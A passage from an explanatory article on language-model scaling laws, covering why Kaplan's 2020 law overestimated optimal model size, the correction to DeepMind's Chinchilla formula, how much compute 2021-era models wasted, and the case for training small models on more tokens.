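The output layer turns the model's final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of their parameter and compute counts. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the output layer accounts for most of the arithmetic in the smallest ones.

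During warm-up, the learning rate rises from zero to its peak. Kaplan's team used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should stop training after 200 million tokens, an eighth of the way through that warm-up. Small models therefore needed extra text to finish warm-up. This made the estimated best number of tokens too high for small compute budgets, so that number seemed to grow too slowly as the budget rose.

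The batches were also too large for small models. With about 524,000 tokens per batch, 200 million tokens allow fewer than 400 updates.

Adding learning-rate decay changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final experiment reached an exponent of 0.50 without decay. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowers the loss considerably, so Hoffmann's team was right that the schedule matters for performance, but it has little effect on the best split between parameters and text.

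Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They estimated the total number of parameters from the number without the embedding tables:

$$N_{\text{total}} \approx N + 47{,}491 \times N^{1/3}.$$

As Kaplan's count grows 1,000-fold, from 1 million parameters to 1 billion, the total grows only about 180-fold, from about 5.7 million to about 1.05 billion. If the best amount of text grows in proportion to the total, it will seem to grow much more slowly than Kaplan's count. Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's study using DeepMind's formula and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan published.

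They also trained five tiny models, with up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two studies disagree about how much of the gap comes from how parameters were counted. Porian's is the stronger evidence because it used much larger models and tested each cause separately. Both show that the 2020 law went wrong because Kaplan's team extrapolated from small models. Embeddings make up only about 0.3% of GPT-3's parameters, so counting them or leaving them out would have made no difference at its size.

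### An error in DeepMind's formula

DeepMind's own analysis contained a mistake. The published formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated the discrepancy. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then fitted the formula again to 240 training runs:

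$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two analyses. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the D term by about 13% for a typical run. The reported uncertainty was also far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

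The correction strengthens the case that the models of 2021 were too large, because all three analyses now agree. But the exact ratio is still uncertain for very large compute budgets. Besiroglu's team found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data at 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 100 times MT-NLG's compute. Even 4 tokens per parameter is more than any dense model above 70 billion parameters in the table had.

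Researchers are still revising the law. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the parabola fits. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that raises the sum of the N and D terms to another power. Its best ratio of D to N differs from Chinchilla's by up to a factor of 100 at the largest compute budgets. These disputes matter most for models far larger than any from 2021.

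### How much compute the extra size wasted

One way to measure the waste is to ask how much less compute a well-split run would need to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses this kind of multiplier to compare Kaplan's advice with Chinchilla's. With Besiroglu's corrected formula, the actual models come out as follows:

| Model | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Compute used, as a multiple of what was needed |
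|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA, in Naver's Studio | 0.077 | 0.132 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 1.6 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 0.059 | 0.132 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.0 |
| MT-NLG | 0.040 | 0.137 | 2.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.126 | 0.112 | 1.0 |

These figures are rough because the formula describes DeepMind's text and tokens and comes from models with at most 16 billion parameters. It is especially uncertain for HyperCLOVA, which Naver trained in Korean. Still, more than two thirds of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from too little text, and a larger model could not have reduced that part. By this formula, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's compute to reach a slightly lower loss than MT-NLG's by training a model with about 53 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.

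GPT-3's final training run would cost an estimated $2.7 million on rented A100s, and about $1.1 million of that would be unnecessary. At the same rental rate, about $4.9 million of the $7.5 million for MT-NLG would be wasted.

In 2022, Ben Cottier estimated a larger reduction in compute, with a model of 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens matching GPT-3's loss using a third of the compute. But he had to use DeepMind's uncorrected formula, and his model has 78 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that Besiroglu's team traced to the fitting error. With the corrected formula, matching GPT-3's loss takes about 41 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, which reduces compute by a factor of 1.6 instead of 3.

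The extra size also made the models more expensive to run. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so GPT-3 needs more than four times as much computation per token as that 41-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's weights would also fit on two 80 GB GPUs instead of the five that GPT-3 needs.

### What the developers could have known

All the models of 2021 came before Hoffmann's paper. Their developers had only one detailed public study of how to split a compute budget, and GPT-3 seemed to confirm its findings. DeepMind also made Gopher too large for its data and discovered this only afterwards.

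A better split would also have required more text than most of the labs had. OpenAI's corpus held 499 billion tokens, so training on 1 trillion would have taken two passes. Microsoft and Nvidia had 339 billion and would have needed five passes. Hoffmann's experiments all used less than one pass, so they don't show how well repeated text would have worked. The alternative was to collect and filter more web pages. DeepMind already had enough text when it trained Gopher, because its MassiveText corpus held about 2.3 trillion tokens.

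Developers also advertised parameter counts. AI21 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both promoted their models as the largest of their kind. Microsoft and Nvidia were demonstrating software for splitting huge models across thousands of GPUs, and a model with 85 billion parameters would have been a weaker demonstration. A very large model was therefore useful for publicity and for demonstrating software, even if a smaller one would have predicted text better. Hoffmann's team acknowledged that the race for size had produced substantial engineering innovation.

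Kaplan's team had warned that its trends would break down, probably around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, and MT-NLG's training took about 9,900. Testing the trends would also have been cheap. The two models that Hoffmann's team compared at 10²¹ FLOP together took less than 1% of GPT-3's compute, or under $20,000 on rented A100s. Any organisation that could train a GPT-3-scale model could have afforded this, but it would first have needed a reason to doubt Kaplan's published scaling law.

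### Training small models for longer

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

The corrected formula shows how the trade-off works. A model with 20 billion parameters could match GPT-3's predicted loss if it trained on about 2.05 trillion tokens, or 103 per parameter. That takes 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 29% more than the 41-billion-parameter model needs but still less than OpenAI used for GPT-3. In return, each generated token costs half as much as with the 41-billion-parameter model. The extra training takes about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, and each generated token saves 4.2 × 10¹⁰, so the smaller model becomes cheaper overall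 after about

$$\frac{5.5 \times 10^{22}}{4.2 \times 10^{10}} \approx 1.3 \text{ trillion tokens}.$$

A research group that runs a few experiments will never generate that much text, but a company that generates 1,000 tokens a day for each of 10 million users would do so in about four months.
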